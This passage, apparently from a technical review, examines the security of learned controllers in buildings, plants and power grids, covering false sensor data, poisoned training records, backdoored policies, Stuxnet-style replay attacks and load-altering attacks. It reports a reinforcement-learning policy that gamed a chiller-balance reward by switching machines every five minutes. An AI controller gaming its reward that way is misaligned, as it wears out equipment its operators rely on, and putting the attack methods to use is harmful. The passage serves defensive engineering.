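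With a margin of 2 °C, the controller in the invented room plans for 25 °C. If an attacker then doubles the apparent strength of the cooling, the room settles at 27 °C and stays within its limit. In a real building, keeping a room colder usually costs more, even when there is no attack. The margin protects only against errors up to the size it was designed for, and an attacker who can edit the stored limit may also be able to edit the margin.

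In a building, robust MPC can greatly reduce the effect of small false readings. Tian, Sun and Qiao (2023), in *Sensor Attacks and Resilient Defense on HVAC Systems*, simulated a building whose heating, ventilation and air-conditioning (HVAC) system followed a power target from the electricity market. The controller set the airflow every 30 seconds and used the model

$$P_t=\dot m_t\,(b_1+b_2T^{r}_t+b_3T^{sa}_t)$$

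where $P_t$ is the power, $\dot m_t$ the airflow, $T^{r}_t$ the room temperature and $T^{sa}_t$ the temperature of the supply air. The measured temperatures determine how much power the controller expects from a given airflow. False temperatures therefore have the same effect as a false plant model, even though the attacker never touches the stored coefficients.

Tian and colleagues designed the false readings to pass a widely used set of fault-detection rules, which flag problems such as supply air that is warmer than the room it should be cooling. The root-mean-square error between actual and target power rose from 0.92 kW to 9.76 kW, but no rule raised an alarm. The attack harmed the building's service to the grid, and the building could lose its place in the energy market if it failed to follow the target.

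The robust controller minimised the expected error under the worst attack within a permitted range of false readings. It cut the error to 2.64 kW, over 70% less than ordinary MPC under the same attack, and kept the room comfortable. A second simulation with more detailed equipment models gave almost the same improvement. But 2.64 kW is nearly three times the error of ordinary MPC with true readings. The test also favoured the defence, because the attack came from the kind of range the controller had planned for. Tian and colleagues found that stronger attacks require the robust controller to plan for a larger range.

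Large false readings need a different response. Xiao and colleagues combine tube MPC with a detector that compares each reading with the state the controller predicted. If the difference is too large, the controller ignores the reading and carries out the next action from its last good plan, which is stored in a buffer. They calculate the required buffer length by assuming that attacks at different steps are independent. If each step had a 30% chance of a large false reading, the chance of five in a row would be only about 0.2%. That assumption may suit occasional interference, but an attacker who controls the connection can falsify every reading until the buffer runs out.

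### Rebuilding the data from a protected part

For controllers built from data, Shinohara and colleagues propose a way to recover from poisoned records. Their starting point is data-enabled predictive control (DeePC), which has no equation for the plant. It cuts past operation into short windows and solves

$$\begin{bmatrix}U_p\\Y_p\\U_f\\Y_f\end{bmatrix}g=\begin{bmatrix}u_p\\y_p\\u_f\\y_f\end{bmatrix}$$

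Each column of the large matrix is one recorded window, with inputs $U$ and outputs $Y$ split into an earlier part $p$ and a later part $f$. The weights $g$ combine the windows so that the earlier part of the mixture matches the plant's most recent inputs and outputs, and the later part is the prediction. With enough varied, noise-free data from a linear plant, DeePC produces the same control actions as MPC with a perfect model. If the recorded outputs are false, the predictions will be too, and there is no separate model for an engineer to inspect.

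Secure DeePC starts with only the protected records and adds small random variations to its actions. Once the live data are varied enough, it learns how the unprotected measurements depend on the protected ones. It uses this relationship to work out what the old unprotected records should have contained, which also reveals where someone altered them. It then returns to full control with the repaired data.

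The team simulated a pendulum balancing on a moving cart. The records of the cart's position and the pendulum's angle were protected, but the records of the cart's speed were poisoned. Ordinary DeePC lost control in all 20 trials. A version that used only the protected records followed its target well but broke the speed limit, because it did not take speed into account. Secure DeePC broke the speed limit slightly at the start, then stayed within every limit.

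That early violation would matter more in a plant where the unprotected measurement is used to prevent damage. A plant with an older controller could perhaps avoid it by collecting the live data while that controller is still running the plant. The method also works only if the protected measurements are enough to determine the plant's full state, and sensor noise makes the reconstruction inexact. Most importantly, the live readings must be genuine, so an attacker who falsifies both the old records and the live measurements can defeat the repair.

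## Equipment damage from permitted control actions

Equipment can wear out or break while every temperature, pressure and voltage stays within its limit. Robust MPC and protected copies of the limits help against tampering but don't prevent such damage. Most limits apply to one variable at one moment, such as a maximum water temperature. Wear also depends on how fast a variable changes, how often it changes, what the rest of the plant is doing, and exactly when a command takes effect.

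For example, each pump start shortens the motor's life slightly, though no single start does noticeable harm. Software that checks commands one at a time would approve another start no matter how many had come before it that day.

### How harm occurs within the limits

| Mechanism | How it causes harm | What matters besides the reading itself |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal fatigue | Metal expands and contracts until cracks form | The number and size of temperature swings |
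| Mechanical fatigue | Repeated loading cracks shafts, blades and welds | The number and size of load changes |
| Frequent starts | Each start strains the motor and the parts it drives | The number of starts and the time between them |
| Pressure surge | A sudden change in flow sends a pressure wave through the pipes | The speed of the change |
| Resonance | Vibration builds up at a machine's natural frequency | The rhythm of the changes, or the running speed |
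| Out-of-phase closing | A generator or motor joins the grid out of step with it | The state of both sides when the breaker closes |

Fatigue and frequent starts usually take months or years to do serious damage, but a pressure surge or closing a breaker out of phase can break equipment in one event. A controller that acts every five minutes is too slow to shake a machine directly, but it could still set a fan to a speed at which the fan vibrates.

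Engineers often estimate fatigue with Miner's rule. If a part goes through $n_i$ cycles of size $i$, and would fail after $N_i$ cycles of that size alone, the share of its life that it has used is

$$D=\sum_i \frac{n_i}{N_i}$$

The rule predicts failure when $D$ reaches 1. Suppose a part survives 100,000 small temperature cycles or 5,000 large ones. In a normal year it goes through 20,000 small and 500 large cycles, which use 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 of its life, so it should last a little over three years. If a new controller doubles both cycle counts, the part uses 0.6 of its life each year and lasts about 20 months, even though every temperature stays in range.

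The size of the cycles can matter more than their number. In this example, one large cycle does as much damage as 20 small ones. If the controller turned 2,000 small cycles into large ones, the part would use 0.68 of its life in a year, and an operator who only counted cycles would not notice because the total would stay the same.

Real temperature records are irregular, so software must first break them into cycles. The usual method, rainflow counting, separates the smaller swings from the larger ones that contain them. Miner's rule ignores the order of the cycles, and real parts can fail well before or after $D$ reaches 1. It is therefore more useful for comparing two controllers on the same plant than for predicting when a part will fail.

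### The Aurora generator test

The best-documented case of damage from ordinary switching commands is Aurora, a test that Idaho National Laboratory ran on a large diesel generator in 2007. It did not involve a learned controller. *Mitigation of the AURORA Threat Through Protection and Control Engineering Practice* (2011), a report from the Electric Power Research Institute, explains that a circuit breaker repeatedly disconnected the generator from the grid and reconnected it out of step until the generator failed. The test relied on commands that operators use routinely, whereas the Stuxnet malware rewrote the control logic of centrifuges in Iran.

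A generator normally turns in step with the grid. If it reconnects out of step, the voltage difference between them drives a current that puts a sudden torque on the shaft. Control Global's *18 years later*, an opinion piece, describes a case in which this damaged fourteen of an engine's sixteen cylinders and the coupling between the engine and the generator.

Francis (2011) told customers of a US transmission company in *NERC Aurora Alert Update* that utilities had known about this hazard for years. Plants normally use a synchronism check, which compares voltage, frequency and phase before it allows a generator to connect. According to Power Magazine's *What You Need to Know (and Don’t) About the AURORA Vulnerability*, the test's planners did not disable any such equipment. Campaigners for new protective hardware wrote that article, but EPRI also describes Aurora as a possible gap in existing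 protection.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, notified the industry in June 2007. In October 2010, it issued a recommendation that covered protection engineering and electronic and physical security (NERC, 2010). Companies had to report their progress every six months until they had finished.

The engineering options that EPRI examined include:

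- synchronism checks on all the breakers that tie a generator to the grid
- locking a breaker open after it trips
- a delay before a breaker can close again
- a dedicated device that detects when a machine has separated from the grid and isolates it.

Some of these options reduce availability. A lockout or delay can keep a healthy generator off the grid longer than necessary. A large change in load can also look like separation, so a very sensitive device might disconnect a generator needlessly.

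Power Magazine reports that the 2010 recommendation was not a binding standard and that only two utilities were installing the dedicated devices at the time, although each cost less than a few thousand dollars.

The learned cooling controllers in working plants don't operate generator breakers, so Aurora is not evidence that they could destroy a generator. It is more relevant to future grid controllers that can switch equipment. EPRI notes that a switching mistake can have the same effect as an attack, so a badly trained policy could cause the damage by accident. A synchronism check at the breaker would block a badly timed closing, whether from an attack or a mistake, provided the policy could not change or bypass the check.

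### Learned controllers that cycle equipment

A controller can also cause gradual wear without an attacker. If its reward counts energy use (including the electricity for restarts) but not wear, switching a machine off whenever the load dips briefly may look like a pure saving, even though each restart strains the motor.

Even a reward intended to limit wear can make it worse. Wong, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to run two simulated chillers. Besides energy and temperature, the reward included a score for sharing the work evenly, because heavy use of one chiller would wear it out sooner. The score was

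$$h=-\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\log p_i$$

where $n$ is the number of chillers and $p_i$ is chiller $i$'s share of the total running time. With two chillers, $h$ is 0 if only one has run and 1 if both have run equally.

A sensible schedule would run one chiller for several hours and then switch to the other, but it would score 0 for balance until the switch. One policy turned the chillers on and off every five minutes, which raised the score almost immediately. At that rate, each chiller would have started about 72 times in a 12-hour simulation. This policy earned a slightly higher total reward than the one with the sensible schedule.

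The team tried penalising frequent cycling, but the policies then struggled to learn anything useful. Splitting the controller into two policies worked better. An upper policy decided which chillers to run and how long to wait before reconsidering, and a lower policy adjusted the water temperature between those decisions. This controller ran each chiller for a few hours at a time and used 10% less energy than the rapidly switching policy, because every start consumes extra energy. All the tests were in simulation, but Wong and colleagues say that the behaviour of RL controllers in their real-world work motivated the study.

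*Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) provides some of the clearest evidence from physical hardware. It describes earlier learned controllers whose rapidly oscillating commands overheated a drone's motors or made it impossible to fly. Published measurements of wear caused by a learned controller in a working plant are hard to find. Developers may have prevented most such wear, since building operators already know to avoid frequent chiller starts.

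### Putting a price on wear

One remedy is to include wear in the reward. *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* (Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey, 2026) does this for a simulated heat pump. The penalty for each compressor start is the price of a new compressor divided by the number of starts it should survive, which comes to about 1.3 cents. The rest of the reward covers electricity and discomfort.

The table compares two learned policies with the heat pump's standard controller over two 14-day periods. One policy was trained with PPO and the other with soft actor-critic (SAC), an RL algorithm that encourages varied actions during training.

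| Period | Controller | Starts per day | Change in energy cost | Change in discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak heating | Standard | 1.07 | | |
| Peak heating | SAC | 0 | +11% | −91% |
| Peak heating | PPO | 4.29 | −31% | −18% |
| Typical heating | Standard | 1.50 | | |
| Typical heating | SAC | 0 | +53% | −33% |
| Typical heating | PPO | 2.64 | −38% | −4% |

The PPO policy cycled the compressor more than the standard controller did, even though each start carried a charge. The charge may have been too small to matter, since four starts a day cost less than six cents. By the study's estimate of compressor life, four starts a day would take over 90 years to wear the compressor out. The result therefore shows a tendency to cycle, but not serious damage.

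The SAC policy never switched the compressor off, but the reward counted the compressor as running at any output above 0.1% of its capacity, a threshold that Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge is lenient. The policy sometimes set the output almost that low. A real compressor that couldn't run so slowly would have had to stop and restart.

They also calculate that the avoided wear in the peak period was worth about twice the cost of the extra electricity. This looks doubtful, because their figure of about 3.5 kWh for two weeks of heating is far too low for a whole house, and the simulator they used normally reports energy and cost per square metre of floor. If their figures are also per square metre, the extra electricity for a 100 m² house would cost about €10, compared with €0.20 of avoided wear.

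Another version penalises only excessive switching. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) simulated a factory's compressed-air system using data from the real one. Their reward gave the fixed-speed compressor an hourly switching allowance that refilled gradually, and penalised the policy for exceeding it. On a representative day, the policy used about 4% less energy than the factory's existing controller. Changing the penalty sizes mainly traded energy savings against steadier pressure and less switching.

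Bezold and colleagues got PPO to learn this task but could not get SAC to learn it reliably, the opposite of what the heat-pump results suggest. Choosing a particular algorithm therefore does not reliably prevent wear.

*A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025), a case study of an Australian university, penalises frequent chiller switching only once the policy has met a set of hard constraints, such as the energy balance. Until then, extra switching doesn't lower the reward, so the policy may learn to cycle the chillers while the constraints are unmet.

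Developers can also train the policy itself to be smoother. Mysore and colleagues subtracted two penalties from the usual training objective $J$:

$$J'=J-\lambda_T\,\lVert\pi(s_t)-\pi(s_{t+1})\rVert-\lambda_S\,\lVert\pi(s_t)-\pi(\bar s_t)\rVert$$

The first penalty discourages large changes in action from one step to the next. The second uses $\bar s_t$, a slightly altered copy of $s_t$, and this kind of penalty also makes a policy less sensitive to false readings. The weights $\lambda_T$ and $\lambda_S$ set the strength of the penalties. On the physical drone, training with these penalties cut power consumption by almost 80% compared with an earlier learned controller. But on a simulated pendulum task, three of four algorithms scored 13–29% worse because the smoother policies took longer to reach the goal.

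*Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that penalising a policy for responding differently to similar observations can prevent changes in action that it needs for a high reward. The paper also notes that a policy penalised only for changing its actions over time can remain sensitive to sensor noise.

### Limits on rates, starts and accumulated wear

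A penalty for wear in the reward function affects only what a policy learns, so it doesn't stop a backdoored policy, or one that receives false readings, from repeatedly cycling a machine. Fixed limits enforced outside the policy can prevent this.

A rate limit restricts how far a setpoint can move at each step, which protects against sudden temperature changes and pressure surges, but it also slows the controller's response. If a controller acts every five minutes and can change a setpoint by at most 0.5 °C each time, a 5 °C change takes 50 minutes. Engineers could allow faster changes towards safer conditions, but an attacker might then use false readings to trigger those changes repeatedly.

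Adding a rate limit after training can also change how the controller behaves. Mysore and colleagues found that the filters used to smooth a controller's output in conventional systems gave inconsistent results with neural networks. Developers should therefore train and test the controller with the rate limit in place.

Minimum run times and rest times prevent frequent starts, but they can force a chiller to keep running after the load falls, or to stay off while the building warms up. Luo and colleagues imposed a minimum interval between chiller switches. Turning a chiller off then required predicting whether the others could meet the demand for the whole interval. Their neural networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so they used hand-written rules to set the number of running chillers. They also didn't let the learned controller choose the order in which chillers start, because balancing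 the machines' running time takes weeks.

A controller can still make poor decisions when it must wait a minimum interval between switches. Wong and colleagues tested one that could switch two chillers only once an hour. It sometimes turned both off to save energy, and the building became too warm.

A wear budget limits the total damage over a longer period. In the Miner's rule example, a budget of 0.3 of the part's life per year allows about 82 small cycles or four large ones per day. The controller can choose when to use them, but once the budget runs out, it may have to accept worse temperatures or higher energy use. An attacker could use up the budget, so the budget should never block an action that the plant needs for safety. A safety filter that considers only the plant's current state can't enforce a budget unless it also receives a record of past cycles.

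### Checking the equipment itself

Condition monitoring checks for signs of wear, such as changes in vibration, motor current or efficiency. It barely affects performance in normal operation, but inspections prompted by warnings, including false ones, may reduce the plant's output. It can also miss early damage, because a fatigue crack may develop for a long time before it is large enough to detect.

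A learned controller can make wear harder to notice by compensating for it, as Luo and colleagues' controller compensated for an inaccurate thermometer. If a worn pump delivers less water, the controller may run it faster, so the flow still looks normal. Operators can detect this by tracking the pump's speed or power against its flow over several months. Such trends give no useful warning of a pressure surge or an out-of-phase closing, which protective equipment has to prevent.

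## Instability when many learned controllers share a grid

Rate limits, wear budgets and condition monitoring protect individual plants, but a grid connects thousands of them. Controllers that are stable on their own can destabilize the grid when many of them respond to the same signal, such as electricity price, grid frequency or voltage, and their combined response changes that signal after a delay.

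### A price that everyone follows

In an invented example, $N$ controllers adjust their electricity use every five minutes. Each cuts its demand by 0.05 MW for every extra dollar per megawatt-hour ($/MWh) in the price. The grid operator bases each price on demand in the previous interval, and each extra megawatt raises the next price by $0.02/MWh. If demand is $x_t$ megawatts above normal, then

$$x_{t+1}=-(0.05N)(0.02)\,x_t=-0.001N\,x_t$$

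With 500 controllers, the factor is −0.5. If demand rises by 100 MW, the higher price pushes it to 50 MW below normal at the next step, then 25 MW above, and the disturbance fades. With 1,500 controllers, the factor is −1.5, so the same rise pushes demand to 150 MW below normal, then 225 MW above, and the swings keep growing. Swings grow when there are more than 1,000 controllers and fade when there are fewer.

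Testing one controller would not reveal this problem, because its own factor is only −0.001. A pilot with 50 controllers would also look safe, since they would reduce a disturbance to a twentieth of its size in one step.

The example assumes that all the controllers respond equally and at the same time, that no other customers respond, and that the operator expects demand to stay as it was. It also sets no limit on how much demand can change. In practice, the swings would stop growing once the controllers had no more demand to cut or add, but they could continue at that size.

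The table shows how two changes to the controllers affect the result. In the last row, each controller tosses a coin at every step. It responds to the new price on heads and otherwise keeps its demand unchanged, which delays its response by a random number of steps.

| Change | Average factor with 1,500 controllers | Number at which swings stop fading |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.5 | 1,000 |
| Each responds half as strongly | −0.75 | 2,000 |
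| Each responds after a random delay | −0.25 | 3,000 |

Weaker responses, however, shift less demand away from expensive periods, and delayed ones are less useful in an emergency. With either change, the swings still return if enough controllers join.

Coordination can remove the cycle. If the controllers tell the operator in advance how they would respond, the operator can calculate a price that accounts for their response. Suppose something adds a steady 100 MW to demand. With 1,500 controllers, the operator would raise the price by $0.80/MWh, the controllers would cut 60 MW, and the remaining 40 MW would require exactly that increase.

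### Theory and simulations of real-time pricing

Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, analysed the same feedback with more general supply and demand curves. In their model, the operator knows what generation costs but not how customers will respond to a price. The market is stable if demand always responds less strongly to price than supply does. In the invented example, supply responds by 50 MW per $/MWh and demand by $0.05N$, so the ratio of demand response to supply response is $0.001N$.

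Large swings can occur before the ratio reaches 1. Roozbehani and colleagues proved an upper bound on volatility that grows in proportion to $1/(1-\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the highest value of the ratio. With 900 controllers in the example, a single disturbance still fades, but a repeated 10 MW disturbance that alternates in time with the price updates builds up to swings of 100 MW.

They also simulated a market with an average demand of about 4 GW and new prices every five minutes. When more than 90% of demand responded to the price, prices were about 51 times as volatile as in a market without real-time pricing. In a second market, where about 30% of demand responded, the ratio was 2.3. The two markets also had different generating costs and customer preferences, so the share of responsive demand doesn't explain the whole difference. In further simulations that varied this share on its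 own, volatility rose as the share increased.

Better forecasting by the operator gave only limited help. Forecasts based on a weighted sum of past demand could calm small disturbances up to a ratio of about 3, but they could not stabilise the market against large disturbances once the ratio exceeded 1.05. Limits on how quickly customers can change their demand would have a stabilising effect, so the rate limits that protect a plant's equipment may also help the grid.

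### Controllers that learn alongside others

A learned controller's training data reflects how other customers behaved when the data was collected. If a policy learns from past prices that electricity is cheap at midnight, and thousands of others learn the same thing and move their demand there, midnight electricity stops being cheap. Retraining on the new prices may then shift all of that demand to 2 a.m.

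Electric cars can create a new peak in this way even if the price does not respond to demand. In another invented example, 1,000 cars each need 14 kWh, and a cheap tariff runs from midnight to 6 a.m. If every 7 kW charger starts at midnight, the cars together draw 7 MW for two hours. Random start times between midnight and 4 a.m. would cut the expected peak to 3.5 MW, and spreading the charging evenly over the six hours would cut it to 2.3 MW. Every owner pays the same in all three cases, so a reward based only on the owner's bill does not favor later starts.

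One remedy is to train the controllers together. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Distributed Voltage Regulation of Active Distribution System*, divided a local grid into areas according to how strongly their voltages affect one another, and assigned one RL agent to each area. The agents learned a joint strategy through central training, then acted on local readings alone, so they did not need fast communication during operation.

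Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks*, built an open-source simulator in which multiple agents control voltage through rooftop solar equipment and devices that compensate for voltage changes. Each agent sees only part of the network. *Safety Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control* (2024) uses this simulator and measures the share of time steps at which every voltage is within its safe range. Brief, scattered violations can lower this score as much as one long oscillation, although the oscillation would probably be more dangerous to a real grid.

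The 2024 method also gives all its agents the same neural network parameters. This makes training more efficient, but every agent would share any flaw or backdoor in the network.

Joint training also works best when the group of controllers stays the same. If one owner retrains or replaces a controller, the others must operate alongside one they never trained with. This is likely on a real grid, where controllers come from competing suppliers. Tests of many independently trained building controllers sharing a real grid are hard to find.

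### Attacks that steer many loads

Broda-Milian and colleagues noted that one building's battery is too small to threaten a grid. However, an attacker might control many loads at once, in what researchers call a load-altering attack. Most studies of these attacks concern hijacked internet-connected appliances, such as air conditioners and car chargers, rather than learned controllers.

*Analysis of IoT-Based Load Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020) distinguishes static attacks, which change demand once, from dynamic ones, which keep changing it. Dynamic attacks require more capability but can do much more harm, because they can destabilise the grid's control loops and cause generators to disconnect.

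Researchers disagree about how large the danger is. *Protecting the Grid against IoT Botnets of High-Wattage Devices* (2018) describes earlier work by Soltan and colleagues in which sudden changes in demand from hijacked appliances destabilised the grid's frequency and caused widespread power line failures. Grids do have defences against sudden changes, whatever the cause. According to the 2020 analysis, automatic load shedding can prevent large blackouts, but an attack could still split the grid into parts or force operators to cut off some customers.

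Grid operators also follow the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to withstand the loss of any single component. For this reason, *Analysis of Cascading Failures Due to Dynamic Load-Altering Attacks* (Goodridge, Zocca and Lakshminarayana, 2023) describes attacks that can start a cascade of failures as rare events. Testing a few attacks without causing a blackout is therefore weak evidence that no attack would work. *Uncovering Load-Altering Attacks Against N-1 Secure Power Grids* (2023) similarly objects that an earlier study considered only a few patterns of attack, such as one spread evenly across the grid, and only a few operating conditions.

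*Analysis of Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (Goodridge, Lakshminarayana and Few, 2022) used a sampling method that finds rare harmful attacks by skipping harmless ones. The study applied the method to a standard two-area test grid and counted an attack as successful if it activated the grid's emergency response. The method identified the locations where altered demand had the greatest effect. The 2023 study used the same approach to examine cascades on a three-area version of the 39-bus test grid.

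How serious these results are depends largely on what the attacker knows and controls. Even if few combinations of loads are harmful, an attack is still dangerous if the attacker can work out which combination to use. The attacker would also need to control enough loads in the right places and have good information about the state of the grid. Simulations on small test grids can show that harmful combinations exist, but not how likely anyone is to achieve one on a real grid.

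Learned controllers could make such an attack easier if many of them rely on the same price feed, forecast or software supplier, because the attacker would need to falsify only one source. With 1,500 controllers in the pricing example, a false price $2/MWh too low would raise demand by 150 MW. Every controller would be working correctly, and the change might not exceed any single site's limits. A second source for the price would help detect the false one, and limits on how quickly each site can change its demand would give the grid operator more time to respond.

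### The Iberian blackout

The blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how conventional controls and protective devices, each following its own rules, can together bring down a grid. The official findings do not list learned controllers among the causes, so the blackout is not evidence about them.

ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, organised the investigation behind *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). The panel found no single cause, but the central problem was high voltage. Voltage depends on reactive power, the energy that flows back and forth between the grid and equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage.

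About half an hour before the 2025 Iberian blackout, voltage, frequency and power flows on the grid began to oscillate. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, attributes the first episode, at 0.63 cycles per second, to the controls of one unnamed renewable power plant. The second episode was a well-known pattern in which generators in Spain and Portugal swing against those in eastern Europe. Operators damped the oscillations partly by reconnecting power lines and reducing exports to France. These measures reduced the current in many lines, and because lines absorb less reactive power when they carry less current, the voltage rose.

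Spain's wind and solar plants made the voltage rise worse because they absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW in the final minute and a half, so they also absorbed less reactive power. A transformer near Granada then disconnected because of high voltage, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Each disconnection further reduced reactive power absorption, which raised the voltage and caused more disconnections. The grid lost more than 2.5 GW of generation in about 78 seconds.

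Some plants disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed. The devices that could have absorbed more reactive power had to be switched manually, which took too long. Automatic load shedding worked as designed, but it was meant mainly for generation shortages. It also disconnected customers' equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so it could not stop the voltage from rising.

In the pricing example, the controllers pushed demand in the right direction but too far, so it swung back and forth. In Spain, each disconnection instead pushed the voltage further in the direction it was already going. Random delays would have slowed this process but not reversed it.

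The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The panel recommends that power plants adjust their reactive power in response to voltage wherever possible, and that operators automate the manually switched devices. This would correct the main weakness, but many more controllers would then be regulating the same voltages, so their settings would need to be coordinated. Bialek warns that engineers still do not understand well how large numbers of inverters, the electronic devices that connect solar and wind plants to the grid, interact. In northern Scotland in 2021, voltage oscillations appeared and disappeared for no apparent reason.

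### Data centers as a source of oscillation

Large data centers can also disturb the grid through their power electronics. *From Grid to Chip* (2026), a review, lists two such events in the United States. In 2022, the controls of a data center's uninterruptible power supply (its backup power) became unstable on Dominion Energy's grid, causing a sustained oscillation at 14.7 cycles per second. In 2023, power electronics at a data center unintentionally cycled once a second, which repeatedly set off a natural oscillation of the grid at 11 cycles per second. The review does not attribute either event to a learned controller.

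AI computing is another source of disturbance, because thousands of processors work in step and their power use rises and falls together. *Designing Grid-Aware Dynamic Specifications for Large Data Center Loads* (2026) warns that a sudden change when a job starts or stops could lower the grid's frequency enough to trigger load shedding. The paper calculates how large and fast these changes can be before they threaten the grid's stability. It also describes using batteries at the data center to smooth its demand.

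*Adaptive Grid-Mode-Aware Hybrid Energy Storage Control for AI Data Center Oscillation Mitigation* (2026) argues that a controller designed to reduce the overall variation in a site's power may use those batteries in a way that leaves the fluctuations that affect the grid's frequency most. A small fluctuation at the frequency where the grid naturally oscillates can matter more than a large one at another frequency. The proposed controller therefore identifies the grid's current oscillation from measurements and adjusts the batteries and supercapacitors, which store energy for short bursts, to reduce the fluctuations that would strengthen it. If many data centers used such controllers, the controllers would all respond to the same oscillation, so engineers would need to test them together as well as individually.

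## Attack surface compared with conventional PLC logic

Attackers can misuse a plant that has no learned controller. In several documented cases, they have rewritten the fixed programs on programmable logic controllers (PLCs). A learned controller therefore makes a plant less secure only if it creates opportunities for attack that fixed logic does not.

### Stuxnet and later attacks on PLCs

The best-documented case is Stuxnet, malware aimed at the centrifuges of Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. A centrifuge separates uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed, and its rotor breaks easily. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two attacks on the rotors, both carried out through PLCs.

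The earlier version infected the PLCs of a protection system that isolated failing centrifuges and relieved excess pressure. It placed itself between the legitimate program and the plant's sensors and valves. During an attack, it replayed a recording of normal sensor readings while changing the valves to raise the gas pressure. The legitimate program kept running but received only the recording, and its commands no longer had any effect. Operators' screens and software alarms used the same false readings.

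The later version changed the rotors' speed and was much simpler. It suspended the legitimate program during the attack, so the speeds stored in the PLC's memory stayed at their last normal values. Langner points out that many accounts wrongly attribute the replayed recording to this version.

Stuxnet reached the PLCs through the Windows computers that engineers use to program them. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, it also hid its changes, so engineers checking a PLC for unfamiliar code would not have seen any. Langner thinks the attackers meant to make centrifuge rotors break early, not to destroy hundreds at once, because a mass failure would have been easy to trace. The extent of the damage is uncertain, because outsiders don't know how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and the problems that inspectors reported at Natanz in 2009 could have had another cause.

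Attackers still rewrite PLC programs. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory issued with six other US agencies, describes attackers who connected to PLCs over the internet using the manufacturers' own programming software. At one site, they installed a program that kept the existing functions but overrode the instructions for staying within safe operating limits. The attackers also disabled shutdown and alarm logic and falsified operators' displays. Some victims suffered disruption and lost money.

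### What defenders gain from fixed logic

Engineers can read a PLC program. If one line stops a pump when a tank is nearly empty, anyone who knows the plant can see an added line that overrides it. Engineers cannot read a neural network's weights in the same way. CISA warns that this opacity makes errors harder to diagnose and correct, which lengthens recovery.

Engineers can also compare the program with a saved copy. This works for a neural network too, as long as the network doesn't change. If it retrains every day, as Luo and colleagues' chiller controller did, last week's copy will differ from today's network even when nobody has tampered with it. PLC programs change so rarely that some plants can lock them physically. The FBI tells owners of Rockwell Automation PLCs to keep the switch on the device in its "run" position, which blocks remote changes to the program.

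Fixed logic is also easier to test. A rule with ten yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 possible combinations, and a computer can check them all. A policy with 50 readings, each divided into 20 bands, has about $10^{65}$. Timers, stored values and PID loops make exhaustive testing impractical for a whole PLC program too, but engineers can test one interlock (a rule that blocks an unsafe action) separately, whereas every output of a neural network may depend on every reading.

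Knowing the logic also helps defenders detect an attack in progress. *SRLR* (2025) recovers a controller's logic and uses it to simulate how the system should behave, so any difference between the simulation and the real plant may indicate tampering. The method detected nearly all false commands injected at the controller's output. It did slightly worse when the controller's configuration had been changed to one that closely resembled the original. Autoencoders, which are general anomaly detectors, struggled to separate false commands from normal ones because they learn only what the data usually looks like, not the controller's logic.

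Defenders could run a similar check on a learned controller by giving a trusted copy of the policy the same readings and comparing the commands. This would reveal an altered command or a swapped policy, but not false readings or a backdoor from training, because the copy would respond the same way. If the policy sometimes makes random choices to explore, as Luo and colleagues' controller did, the copy would have to reproduce them.

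Even with a readable program, all these checks fail if the computer displaying it hides the attacker's changes, as happened with Stuxnet. The comparison therefore has to run on a separate computer that the attacker can't reach.

### What each position gives an attacker

| Attacker's position | Gain against PLC logic | Extra gain with a learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor network | Fixed rules act on false values, and alarms stay silent | Small errors in many readings can add up to a large wrong action |
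| Engineering workstation | New logic, disabled alarms, false displays | A replaced policy, or altered costs and limits |
| Vendor link | Remote changes to the program, if the link allows them | A regular route for setpoints and new models |
| Training data | Usually nothing | Influence over the policy without entering the control network, including backdoors |
| Model file | No equivalent, apart from the readable program | Harmful behaviour that nobody can find by reading the file |
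| Forecast feed | Usually nothing, because most PLC logic uses current readings | Plans based on false weather, prices or demand |

A learned controller adds the least attack surface at the engineering workstation. An attacker who can reprogram a PLC from there can already remove interlocks and send commands directly to the equipment. Replacing the learned policy as well might make the attack harder to detect, but it would not give the attacker any more control over the plant.

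How much more an attacker on the sensor network can gain against a learned controller than against fixed logic depends on how closely anyone checks the readings. Fixed logic often depends on only one or two readings at a time, and an attacker usually has to push one of them past a threshold. Against a policy that combines dozens of readings, the attacker can make a much smaller change to each, which checks are less likely to catch. If nothing checks the readings, the attacker can report a cold room as hot, and either kind of controller will respond wrongly.

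Training data and forecasts are the clearest additions to the attack surface. Both can come from outside the control network, from sources that operators of a conventional plant have little reason to protect.

### The same attack on two building controllers

In *Vulnerability of Building Energy Management against Targeted False Data Injection Attacks*, Ge, Norouzi and colleagues (2023) tested conventional control and model predictive control (MPC) under the same kind of attack. They simulated a five-room commercial building with a heat pump, run either by MPC or by some fixed rules and proportional-integral (PI) control, which is PID without the derivative term.

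The attacker falsified the temperature reading from the south room by up to 5 degrees in either direction. An optimisation program calculated the errors that would make the heat pump work hardest. Ge and colleagues chose the south room because attacks on its sensor did the most harm.

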